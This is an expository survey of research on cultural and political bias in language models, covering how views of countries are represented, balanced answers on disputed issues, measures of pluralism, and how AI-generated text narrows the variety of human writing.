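Languages with less text on the web can be more exposed to state media than Chinese is, because one well-funded publisher can dominate them more easily. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in north-western China.

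*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a pro-Russian network that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data rather than to reach readers. In response, TildeOpen's developers filtered their Russian text for state propaganda. Such filtering can't restore the criticism that censorship kept off the web.

These results don't necessarily contradict Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that language alone hardly helped. Waight and colleagues tested whether answers move towards a government's position, while Wedgwood and colleagues tested whether they move towards the population's. Prompting in a language can bring out a perspective that is common in its text, and that perspective may be the government's.

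### When naming a country draws a cliché

Naming the country works better than changing the language, but it can replace a default with a stereotype. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians and 31% of Americans call it unacceptable. With no country in the prompt, the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would respond, it gave 73.9%, and its explanation was that Russians hold conservative views and follow Orthodox morality. It gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose that answer.

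Tao and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a person from a given country improved the match for 71% of countries and territories. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the match worsened for Finland, where the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

More recent models show the same unevenness. In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, naming a country helped most with questions about religion, and Jordan, Egypt and India were among the countries that gained most. It helped much less with questions about trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how trusting Indians are and missed the high trust that Chinese respondents report. Naming Britain, Canada or the United States helped little or made the answers worse. The models apparently encode a rough picture of each country, which is useful when the country differs from the default in well-known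 ways.

That picture also tends to be out of date. Daryani and colleagues compared each model's description of a country with past surveys to find the closest match. Gemini's descriptions best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 years older than the latest one, and Claude's best matched surveys 7 years older. In ten countries whose values had shifted steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only about half to two thirds of the shift. Putting the year in the prompt made almost no difference. A user who asks what Thais are like today may therefore get a somewhat outdated description presented as current.

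The wording of the request also matters. As the table shows, "How do you think someone from… would answer?" usually gives a closer match than "I am from…". But ordinary users are more likely to mention where they live than to ask how their compatriots would answer. It also isn't clear that they want their country's average opinion, since an Egyptian who asks for advice about a divorce hasn't asked what most Egyptians think of divorce.

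### Is a country a culture?

Every survey result in this section uses the country as its unit, which many researchers object to. *FineWeb-CLaR* notes that evaluations often conflate language, nationality, ethnicity, geography and culture. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a country hides the disagreement within it. With 42% of Russians on one side of a question and 31% on the other, a model has no single Russian answer to give. The map simplifies further by reducing a way of life to ten questions and two numbers.

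This objection makes the pattern harder to interpret but doesn't remove it. GPT-4o's answers were still much closer to the average Finn's than to the average Jordanian's, and random error would not have placed model after model on the same side of the map. But a secular graduate in Amman may agree with the models more often than a churchgoing farmer in Finland does. Nguyen and Ahmad cite earlier findings by Santurkar and others that models' opinions resemble those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. If so, what looks like a Western default may partly be the default of a social class that exists in every country but is larger, and writes more of the web, in some of them. National averages can't separate the two, but the surveys also record respondents' education and income, so researchers could compare groups within each country.

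## Why do answers on disputed questions end in the same balanced summary?

In a survey, a model has to pick an option. When people ask about a disputed subject in their own words, the reply often describes two familiar positions at about equal length, leaves out other views, and ends by noting that reasonable people disagree.

Suppose a valley is divided over a proposed dam. Of the residents, 60% want it for the jobs and electricity, 25% oppose it because of the cost, and 15% would accept it only if the builders first moved their family graves. An assistant gives a paragraph to the jobs and a paragraph to the cost, and never mentions the graves. In effect, it has given the three positions weights of 50, 50 and 0. The total variation distance between two sets of shares is half the sum of the differences, ignoring signs:

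½ × (|60 − 50| + |25 − 50| + |15 − 0|) = 25 percentage points

The objection about cost has gained 25 points, 10 from the majority and 15 from the people with graves in the valley. A single answer has therefore both created false balance by making a lopsided split look even and left out a minority view. Weighting the two positions by their support (71 to 29) would reduce the distance to 15 points, but reducing it further would require mentioning the graves.

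The calculation assumes that an answer should reflect local opinion. That is reasonable when the question is whether the dam is worth the money, but not when the question is whether the rock beneath can support the dam.

### Three standards for a good answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three standards a model could meet. Overton pluralism means covering every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means faithfully taking the view a user requests. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as members of a chosen population would.

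These standards conflict. Suppose 100 people ask about the dam. Under the distributional standard, 60 read only about jobs, 25 only about cost and 15 only about graves. Under the Overton standard, all 100 read the same answer, which includes all three views. Neither standard suits a resident who wants a speech against the dam for a public meeting. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to meet every standard. They suggest the Overton standard for advice, the steerable one for writing help, and the distributional one for simulating surveys.

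Coverage alone doesn't cure false balance either, as the dam shows.

| Answer about the dam | Views covered | Distance from local opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Majority view only | 1 of 3 | 40 points |
| Two views, equal weight | 2 of 3 | 25 points |
| Three views, equal weight | 3 of 3 | 27 points |
| Three views, weighted by support | 3 of 3 | 0 points |

Adding the graves at equal length gives a third of the answer to a concern held by 15% of the residents, which leaves the answer slightly further from local opinion than the two-sided version. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, as in the last row. But there are seldom polls on a local dam, and models are poor at estimating the figures. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models could not accurately rank opinions from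 Reddit threads by popularity.

The *Roadmap* definition of "reasonable" also has problems. Under it, a view is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The second condition could admit a popular falsehood unless someone excludes it. It also sets no minimum size, so it doesn't settle whether 15% of a valley's residents is enough.

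Steering also has limits. *POW* (2025) mapped the positions that models would argue for on an economic and a social axis. Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67% of the map and DeepSeek-R1 only 1%. When a user asks for a group's view, such as "the farmers' view" of the dam, a model may also reduce the group to one opinion. Wang and colleagues compared models' impersonations of groups with real members' answers and concluded that models both misportray groups and flatten them, giving answers that vary less than the members' own.

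### How many views an answer covers

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models' answers cover people's views by asking the people themselves. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each of them three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's view as covered by an answer if the group's average rating was at least 4.

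On gun control, the votes produced six groups. An answer that satisfied only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% who wanted some regulation but affirmed the right to own guns would cover two of the six views and score 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by the size of its group, so the same answer would score 0.66.

The models averaged 0.39 out of 1, or 0.48 with weighting. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the unweighted score to only 0.687.

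The typical answer may have mentioned more than two views in five, because people may want more than a passing sentence before they call themselves "mostly represented". Answers that satisfied only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored lower. Evidently, the models' answers often failed to satisfy the largest group too, though Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that ratings from large groups are simply noisier.

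Mundada and colleagues found that models' answers also covered fewer opinions when the prompt revealed what the user already believed. They split the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into single opinions, clustered them, and checked which ones appeared in the answers. Reddit users don't represent the general public, but this matters less here than it would for the absolute scores, because the finding compares answers from the same model.

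An answer can mention every point people raise and still miss how they combine those points. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared human and model-written book reviews. Gemini 2.5, prompted to write as different personas, touched on 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised. It covered a considerably smaller share of whole perspectives, meaning the combinations of points that individual reviewers made. A summary of the dam dispute could likewise list jobs, cost and graves without conveying the position of someone who needs one of the jobs and whose grandmother is buried there.

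A balanced summary can leave out many of the ways people frame an issue. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark based on public comments about proposed US regulations, used a model to extract commenters' framings of each proposal. About a dozen comments per proposal produced roughly 25 distinct framings, after merging near-duplicates.

Of course, a model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can produce, including some that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs two measures:

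Coverage = supported views in the answer ÷ all supported views

Validity = supported views in the answer ÷ all views in the answer

If the answer about the dam included two invented objections alongside the jobs and the cost, its coverage would still be two thirds, but its validity would fall from 1 to one half.

### Diversity across many answers

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted factual claims instead of opinions. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 wordings for each. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing. With p_i as the share of claims in group i, diversity is

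D = exp(−sum of p_i ln p_i)

The result is the number of equally common claims that would have the same diversity. For the dam, the same formula gives 2.55 for local opinion and 2 for the two-sided summary.

Larger samples contain more rare claims, so Wright and colleagues cut the samples to a similar estimated completeness before comparing their diversity. GPT-5, the most diverse model, scored 2,621 on average. The text of up to 40 Google results per topic scored 3,110, or 18.7% more, and the true gap is probably larger because the search samples were less complete. But diversity rose over about three years in every model family except Qwen. This is evidence against a steady collapse, although larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

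This measure treats true and false claims alike. It also pools answers to 200 different prompts, so it describes what many users see collectively. A model that gave each user a different, incomplete set of claims would score well on it.

The missing claims follow a pattern. Wright and colleagues compared models' English answers with Wikipedia articles about topics from eight countries. The answers reflected the English article significantly more than the local-language one for five of the countries, and the reverse was true for none.

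The narrowing occurs even when the answer is a number. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how many hours a 12-year-old can be left home alone. The models' answers were broadly in the human range but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers were also closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. Repeated answers from one model should vary less than answers from hundreds of people, so some of the uniformity is unsurprising. But people who ask a chatbot for a reasonable figure probably don't realise how much other people's figures would differ.

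### Neutral on abortion, favourable on cutting emissions

Models don't always give a balanced summary on disputed questions. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compiled 212 political issues and a large set of templates, such as "write a blog about", from real users' requests. It combined each issue with 1,000 templates, ran the prompts on eight models from 2024, and used one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, to classify the stance of every response.

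On 180 of the issues, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's responses took the same stance, which was neutral on 69 issues and positive or negative on 111. Few people would want balance on some of these, such as domestic violence or the Holocaust. However, the model wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion but favourably about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, which Americans also disagree about. On 17 of the 20 issues with voter data, the models' stances were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans. The voter data came from volunteers on a voting website, and the 20 issues may not be typical of American politics.

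A user who requests one side may get some of the other side anyway. When the prompt asked for a positive text, GPT-4o-mini's typical response was positive but included opposing points on 77 of the 212 issues, and the same happened with negative texts on 86 issues. This hedging is a fault under the steerable standard, and Röttger and colleagues classify it as a distortion because the user didn't ask for it. Under the Overton standard it is a merit. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) records it as acknowledging opposing viewpoints and treats it as a sign that a model considers counterarguments.

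A bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most people's views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage of views tended to seem more politically slanted to users (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). They compared only seven models on 15 questions, so this could easily be chance.

### Does the balance come from web text or company policy?

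Pretraining corpora contain plenty of text that presents both sides of a dispute, including encyclopedia articles, news explainers and school essays, and a model could learn to write balanced summaries from these. Wikipedia is a less likely source for giving both sides equal space, because its policy is to cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources.

The most direct evidence comes from Lake, Choi and Durrett's *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), which asked a small Llama 2 model 434 short controversial questions, five times each, before and after post-training. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat version mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently. Post-training therefore made the two-sided answer this model's default, regardless of what the pretraining corpus contained.

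But post-training probably didn't have to teach the form from scratch. The base model's stances also became more consistent when the prompt included a few example answers. When the prompt also hinted at the content, the base model's answers could resemble the chat model's about as closely as the chat model's answers resembled one another. This match is weaker evidence because the hints revealed some of the wording. Still, the most likely explanation is that models learn the form from web text and post-training selects it.

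Companies have also said openly that they want something like this. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI sets the goal that ChatGPT be objective by default, with the user in control. Its list of biases includes "asymmetric coverage", which means stressing one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side. Another OpenAI post, *Intellectual freedom by design*, describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum.

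In November 2025, Anthropic described a method it calls character training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that are closer to a set of written traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration without taking sides. Anthropic has used such traits since early 2024. It also puts instructions about even-handedness in Claude's system prompt and reports that these can make a substantial difference. Since a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, that part of the effect comes from Anthropic's policy rather than from training data.

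The two companies' tests measure different things, although both describe their aim as avoiding political bias.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics |
| Design | Five versions of each question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | The same request from two opposing sides |
| What the grader looks for | Five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and personal opinions | Equal depth and helpfulness on both sides |
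| Main result | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones | Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% |

A model could do very well on Anthropic's main measure by writing two equally good one-sided essays, so the test is closer to the steerable standard than to coverage. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure includes responses about things like recipes and spreadsheets, so it is little help in judging how often answers to political questions are biased.

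Neither account reports training the same model with and without the policy, which would best isolate the policy's effect. The 30% improvement comes from comparing different generations of models, which will have differed in many other ways.

Comparisons between companies offer some indirect clues. In *IssueBench*, four model families had nearly identical default stances, with an average difference between two models of at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models vary far more in their willingness to argue a requested side. In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Llama 4 scored 66%, although each company's settings differed. *POW* found an even wider range. The defaults may come from something the companies share, while the treatment of requests may depend on each company's own choices. The shared element could be web text or similar post-training data, some of it written by other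 companies' models.

Röttger and colleagues say that their results can't determine the cause. For example, models may favour same-sex marriage because a developer trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, and not because of any party's influence. The clearest differences between models in *IssueBench* were on two issues in Chinese politics, where the Chinese model Qwen was less critical than the rest. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found that a model's origin also helps to predict its slant on American governance and foreign policy. But Chinese and American developers differ in both their data and their policies, so comparing models by origin can't show which of these causes the slant.

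The choice of which two positions to present is the least understood part. Lake and colleagues labeled answers by stance (yes, no, both or other), but these labels don't show which arguments an answer includes. They also checked whether the chat model's answers left out useful information that the base model gave, and found little missing. But that comparison can't detect a view that neither model mentions, as might happen with the graves.

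### The case for balance, and against it

The strongest reason for balance is probably scale. A popular assistant's slant reaches millions of readers, often in texts they publish under their own names, while a columnist is one voice among many. Röttger and colleagues cite experiments in which model-written text significantly changed readers' attitudes. Anthropic also argues that a model fails to help users form their own judgements if it makes a better case for one side.

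Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes research in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models, and more users trusted a neutral stance. A two-sided answer can also be better for the individual reader. Lake and colleagues found that one answer from the chat model often contained useful information that the base model gave only across several attempts.

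Companies also have a commercial motive. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), an executive order by President Trump requires chatbots to be free of political bias if their makers do business with the US government. But the order's definition of bias refers to the government's own positions on contentious issues such as diversity programmes, so a company that follows it may shift the midpoint of its chatbot's answers without making them neutral.

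Presenting both sides of a question that has an answer creates false balance. For example, Lake and colleagues' 434 questions included whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and their method counts an answer that presents both sides as more pluralistic. Anthropic tries to avoid false balance with a policy that calls for factual accuracy and reserves multiple perspectives for cases without empirical or moral consensus.

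Minority positions are harder to protect, partly because the tests are designed around two sides. A model that argued equally well for and against the dam would get full marks on Anthropic's paired prompts even if it knew nothing about the graves. OpenAI's rubric could in principle penalise leaving them out, but its prompts vary only from liberal to conservative, and both companies concentrated on American politics. Automated grading is another weakness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one was neutral in tone but didn't do what the user had asked.

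Writing a balanced answer also requires deciding which questions are still open. All the models tested in *IssueBench* wrote overwhelmingly in favour of legalising same-sex marriage, while about 62% of the Republican voters in the comparison data opposed it. Many of those voters would object to an answer that left out their view, but people who regard marriage as a basic right would call it false balance to give that view equal space. A coverage score can't settle this disagreement, because researchers have to decide which views count as reasonable before they can calculate the score.

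## How alike is generated text, and does it make human writing more alike?

Researchers can measure how similar two answers are without deciding which views are reasonable. They only need a way to compare texts, which also lets them test whether generated text varies less than human writing and whether people who use generated text start to write like one another.

### Scoring how alike two texts are

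An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score for two texts is the cosine similarity of their lists, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings often have more than a thousand numbers, but this example uses two. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and the products of their matching numbers add up to 24, so their similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0, because the products are 12 and −12.

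To score a set of answers, researchers average the similarity scores of every pair, 1,225 of them for fifty answers. Suppose three answers compare time to a river, a stream and a thief. If the river and stream answers score 0.9 together, and the thief answer scores 0.5 with one and 0.4 with the other, the mean pairwise similarity is 0.6.

A high similarity score means little by itself, because two answers to the same question share a topic. The embedding model can also distort the result. One trained mostly on English might place all Basque sentences close together just because they are in Basque.

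A lexical check compares texts without using embeddings. It takes every run of four characters in each text and divides the number of runs the texts share by the number of distinct runs across the two. For example, "time flies" and "time flows" have seven runs each, counting the space as a character. They share four of ten distinct runs, so the score is 0.4. This check misses paraphrases, since words like "river" and "stream" have no runs in common, but it doesn't depend on what an embedding model learned.

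### Repetition within a model and between models

The river metaphors came from one of 100 open-ended prompts that Jiang and colleagues ran on more than 70 models. They chose the prompts from about 26,000 such questions that people had asked a chatbot. Each of the 25 models they describe in detail answered every prompt 50 times. In 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2, but those pairs mostly concern different subjects, so they show little beyond how unrelated answers score.

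Jiang and colleagues then tried settings meant to increase variety. They raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, which discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, here a tenth. There were fewer near-copies, but 81% of pairs still scored above 0.7 and 61.2% above 0.8. Min-p's threshold rises with the top token's probability, which limits how much variety it can allow when a model is too confident. If the top token has a probability of 95%, the threshold is 9.5%, which no other token can reach.

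The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from a Chinese and an American company, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. The researchers suggest that the companies may share sources of data or train on text generated by one another's models, but they couldn't check either explanation.

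*Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) describes research by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which chatbots matched or exceeded people on individual creative tasks, but the chatbots' answers were much like each other's. Grading answers one at a time would not reveal this similarity.

### Are people's answers any more varied?

Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, took human answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of prompts and replies by volunteers. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with three or more human answers, and had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times, producing 448,500 outputs.

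Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from two people. Answers from two different models scored 0.750, so taking the second answer from a different model closes only about half of the gap. The gap between one model and many people appeared in all 13 languages, on every measure tested.

| Measure | Same model, repeated | Different people |
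|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.857 | 0.657 |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 0.870 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 0.866 | 0.666 |
| Shared four-character runs | 0.275 | 0.133 |
| Shared runs, first 500 characters | 0.268 | 0.130 |

The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, and longer texts tend to share more runs. The last row corrects for this by cutting every answer to 500 characters, which barely changed the result. The correction is rough because it often compares the opening of a model's answer with a person's whole answer.

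The comparison uses only about three human answers per prompt. That makes the figure for any one prompt unreliable, but it shouldn't bias the average over 390 prompts. A bigger problem is that the three answers come from three people, while the 50 come from one model. No volunteer answered the same question 50 times, and one person's answers would presumably be much alike too. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that most people hear from many other people but consult the same model. That is a fair point about the effect on readers, but comparing different models with different people is a better way to judge the models themselves, and it reduces the gap from 0.200 to 0.093.

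In Basque even that gap reverses, and people's answers are more alike than those of different models. Basque also has the smallest gap between one model and many people, at 0.076, compared with 0.270 in Russian. Some of the apparent variety in the models' Basque comes from bad text, because the smallest models produced incoherent strings in languages they had barely learned, and such strings are seldom similar to each other.

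### The better a model knows a language, the more it repeats itself

Davey and colleagues found that models tended to repeat themselves more in the languages they knew better, the opposite of what we would expect if scarce training text were the whole explanation for sameness. They scored 21 of the models on translating sentences from English into each of the other 12 languages. A model that was one standard deviation better at translating into a language had a gap about 0.04 larger in that language. The number of Wikipedia articles in a language, a rough measure of how much text there is to learn from, did not reliably predict the gap.

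The relationship comes from comparing models within a language. Models that are better at Polish, for example, vary less when they write it. Averaged over models, languages with better translation scores did not have larger gaps. The finding therefore mostly concerns which models converge, and the more capable ones may also have had more post-training.

Poor text could produce the same pattern, since it makes weak models look varied. The result held when the researchers dropped the cases where a model often answered in the wrong language, but this does not rule out poor text in the right language. Basque is the only language in the set with very little text, and ten of the 13 languages are European.

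Sparse training data and repetitive output seem to be partly separate problems. OLMo-7B described neighbours from rarely mentioned cultures as wearing T-shirts because its corpus contained little else to connect with them. But a capable model writing about time in English still compares it to a river, even though its training data contained thousands of metaphors.

### Where "delve" comes from

Similarity scores show that texts are alike without showing what they have in common. Single words are easier to follow. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from epidemiology, where researchers estimate a pandemic's toll by comparing actual deaths with the number they would have expected. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024, they extended each word's trend from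 2021 and 2022 in a straight line to estimate what share of 2024 abstracts should have contained it. With p as the actual share and q as the expected one, they calculated

excess ratio r = p ÷ q

excess gap δ = p − q

The ratio is better for finding increases in rare words, and the gap is better for common ones. A word that goes from 0.1% of abstracts to 1% has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.9 percentage points. A word that goes from 50% to 60% has a ratio of 1.2 but a gap of 10 points. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in 13.8 times as many. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

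Words can also surge because people are writing more about a subject, as "Ebola" and "lockdown" did. But of the 454 words with unusual growth in 2024, 379 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives.

By combining such words, Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had been written or edited with a language model. The true share could be higher, because an edited abstract may contain none of the marker words. It could also be somewhat lower, because some scientists may have picked up these words and now use them without a model's help. The estimate was about 5% for Britain and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Native English speakers may use models less or be better at deleting the marker words.

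The reason models prefer these words is less clear. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took up to 100,000 news sentences per language, cut each in half, had GPT-4.1-mini finish them, and compared its wording with the original endings. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists', while "additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's and none of the journalists'. The temperature was 0, which exaggerates any preference, but the ranking of overused words hardly changed at 0.7. Simply matching the word frequencies of news text would not produce these differences.

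Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Juzek suggests that models may learn this preference from English text or from raters of English answers and carry it over to other languages. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these two sources. But models differ in which English words they overuse most. The ranking for GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.85 with Claude Haiku's but only 0.46 with Gemini's.

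The preference can also weaken between versions. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that the early GPT models strongly favoured "delve" when editing people's texts, and that GPT-5 favoured it much less. This suggests that OpenAI can change such preferences in later training, although outsiders can't see what it did.

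### What happens when people write with a model

If a scientist pastes a paragraph by ChatGPT into a paper, the published text becomes more like other people's, but the scientist's own way of writing may not change. Most experiments measure the effect on the text.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025, now published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) studies over 880,000 texts and includes one such experiment. The researchers had three models polish or rephrase 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then measured how much a combined score for writing complexity varied from text to text.

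They report that the variance fell by 21–50% where the change was statistically significant, although one of those cases works out at about 18%. Because variance is a squared quantity, a fall of 21–50% means that a typical text's distance from the average shrank by about 11–29%. In the main results, the variance fell significantly in ten of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source. It rose by 23% in another, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

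The meaning of the texts changed little, but the rewritten versions revealed less about their authors, which some authors might welcome for privacy. Classifiers that predicted an author's age group, gender, personality or politics scored about six points lower on average on the rewritten versions, and they more often misclassified Republicans as Democrats.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) let writers choose whether to accept the AI's suggestions, whereas participants in the previous experiment could not reject a rewrite. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short texts about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and an email asking for leave. Just over half saw suggestions of up to ten words as they typed, and could accept them with the tab key.

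The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find out whose writing had changed, the researchers compared people who had suggestions with people from the other country who had none. The Indians' texts moved toward the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' moved toward the Indians' by 0.12.

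The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Most Indian participants kept typing instead of accepting these. Sushi appeared in three of the 36 essays they wrote with suggestions and in none of the 24 they wrote without, which is too few to show that the model changed anyone's choice. The suggestions more visibly affected how they described Indian subjects. One person who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, with suggestions, wrote of family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

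The tiny p-values overstate the evidence, because the main test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent although they come from only 118 people. Part of the increase in similarity is also unavoidable, because the same model produced about half of the text in the Indians' assisted essays and 42% in the Americans'.

Other experiments have had similar results. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI. On average, the work became more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. The exact figure, d = 0.334, comes from a shorter version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a typical pair of AI-assisted pieces is more alike than about 63% of pairs made without AI. Researchers usually call an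 effect of that size small. The effect was larger when the task limited what people could write about.

De Rooij and Biskjaer note that ideas can become more alike across users even as each person's creativity improves. They also compare the effect to fixation, in which seeing examples narrows the ideas people have afterwards, according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. Psychologists have long known about fixation, but many people now get their examples from the same few models.

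AI can add variety too. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that AI rewrites of news articles could raise or lower the diversity of coverage. Even rewrites that resemble each other add diversity if they differ from what newspapers have already published. But rewrites by DeepSeek-V3.2 left out the names of people, places and organisations more than twice as often as journalists' adaptations did.

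### Do people keep the words afterwards?

Yakura and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's influence on people's word choice lasts after the conversation ends. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, chosen at random (for example, "mug" instead of "cup"). When participants described a picture aloud during the game, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17% of the time. When they described new pictures without the chatbot, after three minutes of unrelated tasks, the figures were 58% and 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

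This is good evidence that a short chat changes the words people use next. But people also pick up words from each other, and Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as similar in size to those in studies of human conversation. The participants already knew both words, and the researchers did not check whether they still said "mug" a week later. A meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that homogenisation may persist after people stop using AI, though they word this cautiously.

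### Changes in published text since 2022

Time trends cover far more writing than any experiment, but they give weaker evidence of cause. In the larger part of their study, Sourati and colleagues tracked Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. Variance in writing complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release.

Variance in the abstracts was already falling before 2022 and then fell faster. Month by month, a rise in the share of AI-written texts tended to precede a fall in variance for the abstracts and the stories, but not for the news. The best-fitting delay for the stories was 20 months, which is long for a series of only 83 months. Variance in the news dropped sharply as soon as ChatGPT came out, when few local reporters can have been using it. The trends include AI-written texts, so variance could fall without any human author writing differently.

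Juzek measured the trend in more languages. For each of the 34, he took the 20 words that GPT-4.1-mini overused most and counted them in news from before and after ChatGPT's release. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while words that the model and the journalists used equally often became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, by as much as 88.9% in Romanian, and less common in eight, including Persian (by 33.2%) and Japanese (by 29.9%).

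The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, which could account for much of the spread between languages. The data doesn't record which site a sentence came from. Juzek treats the result as a correlation and doesn't claim that the languages themselves are becoming more similar.

Speech is a better test of whether people's own use of language has changed, because nobody can paste text into an unscripted conversation. Yakura and colleagues transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged spontaneous. They estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release, a technique called synthetic control. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate in science and technology podcasts, about 30% more common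 in education and business podcasts, and slightly less common in sports podcasts.

Some of the speakers may have been discussing the word "delve", which was becoming notorious by then. But 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most became more common, though the increase was statistically credible for only 13. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, the effect disappeared.

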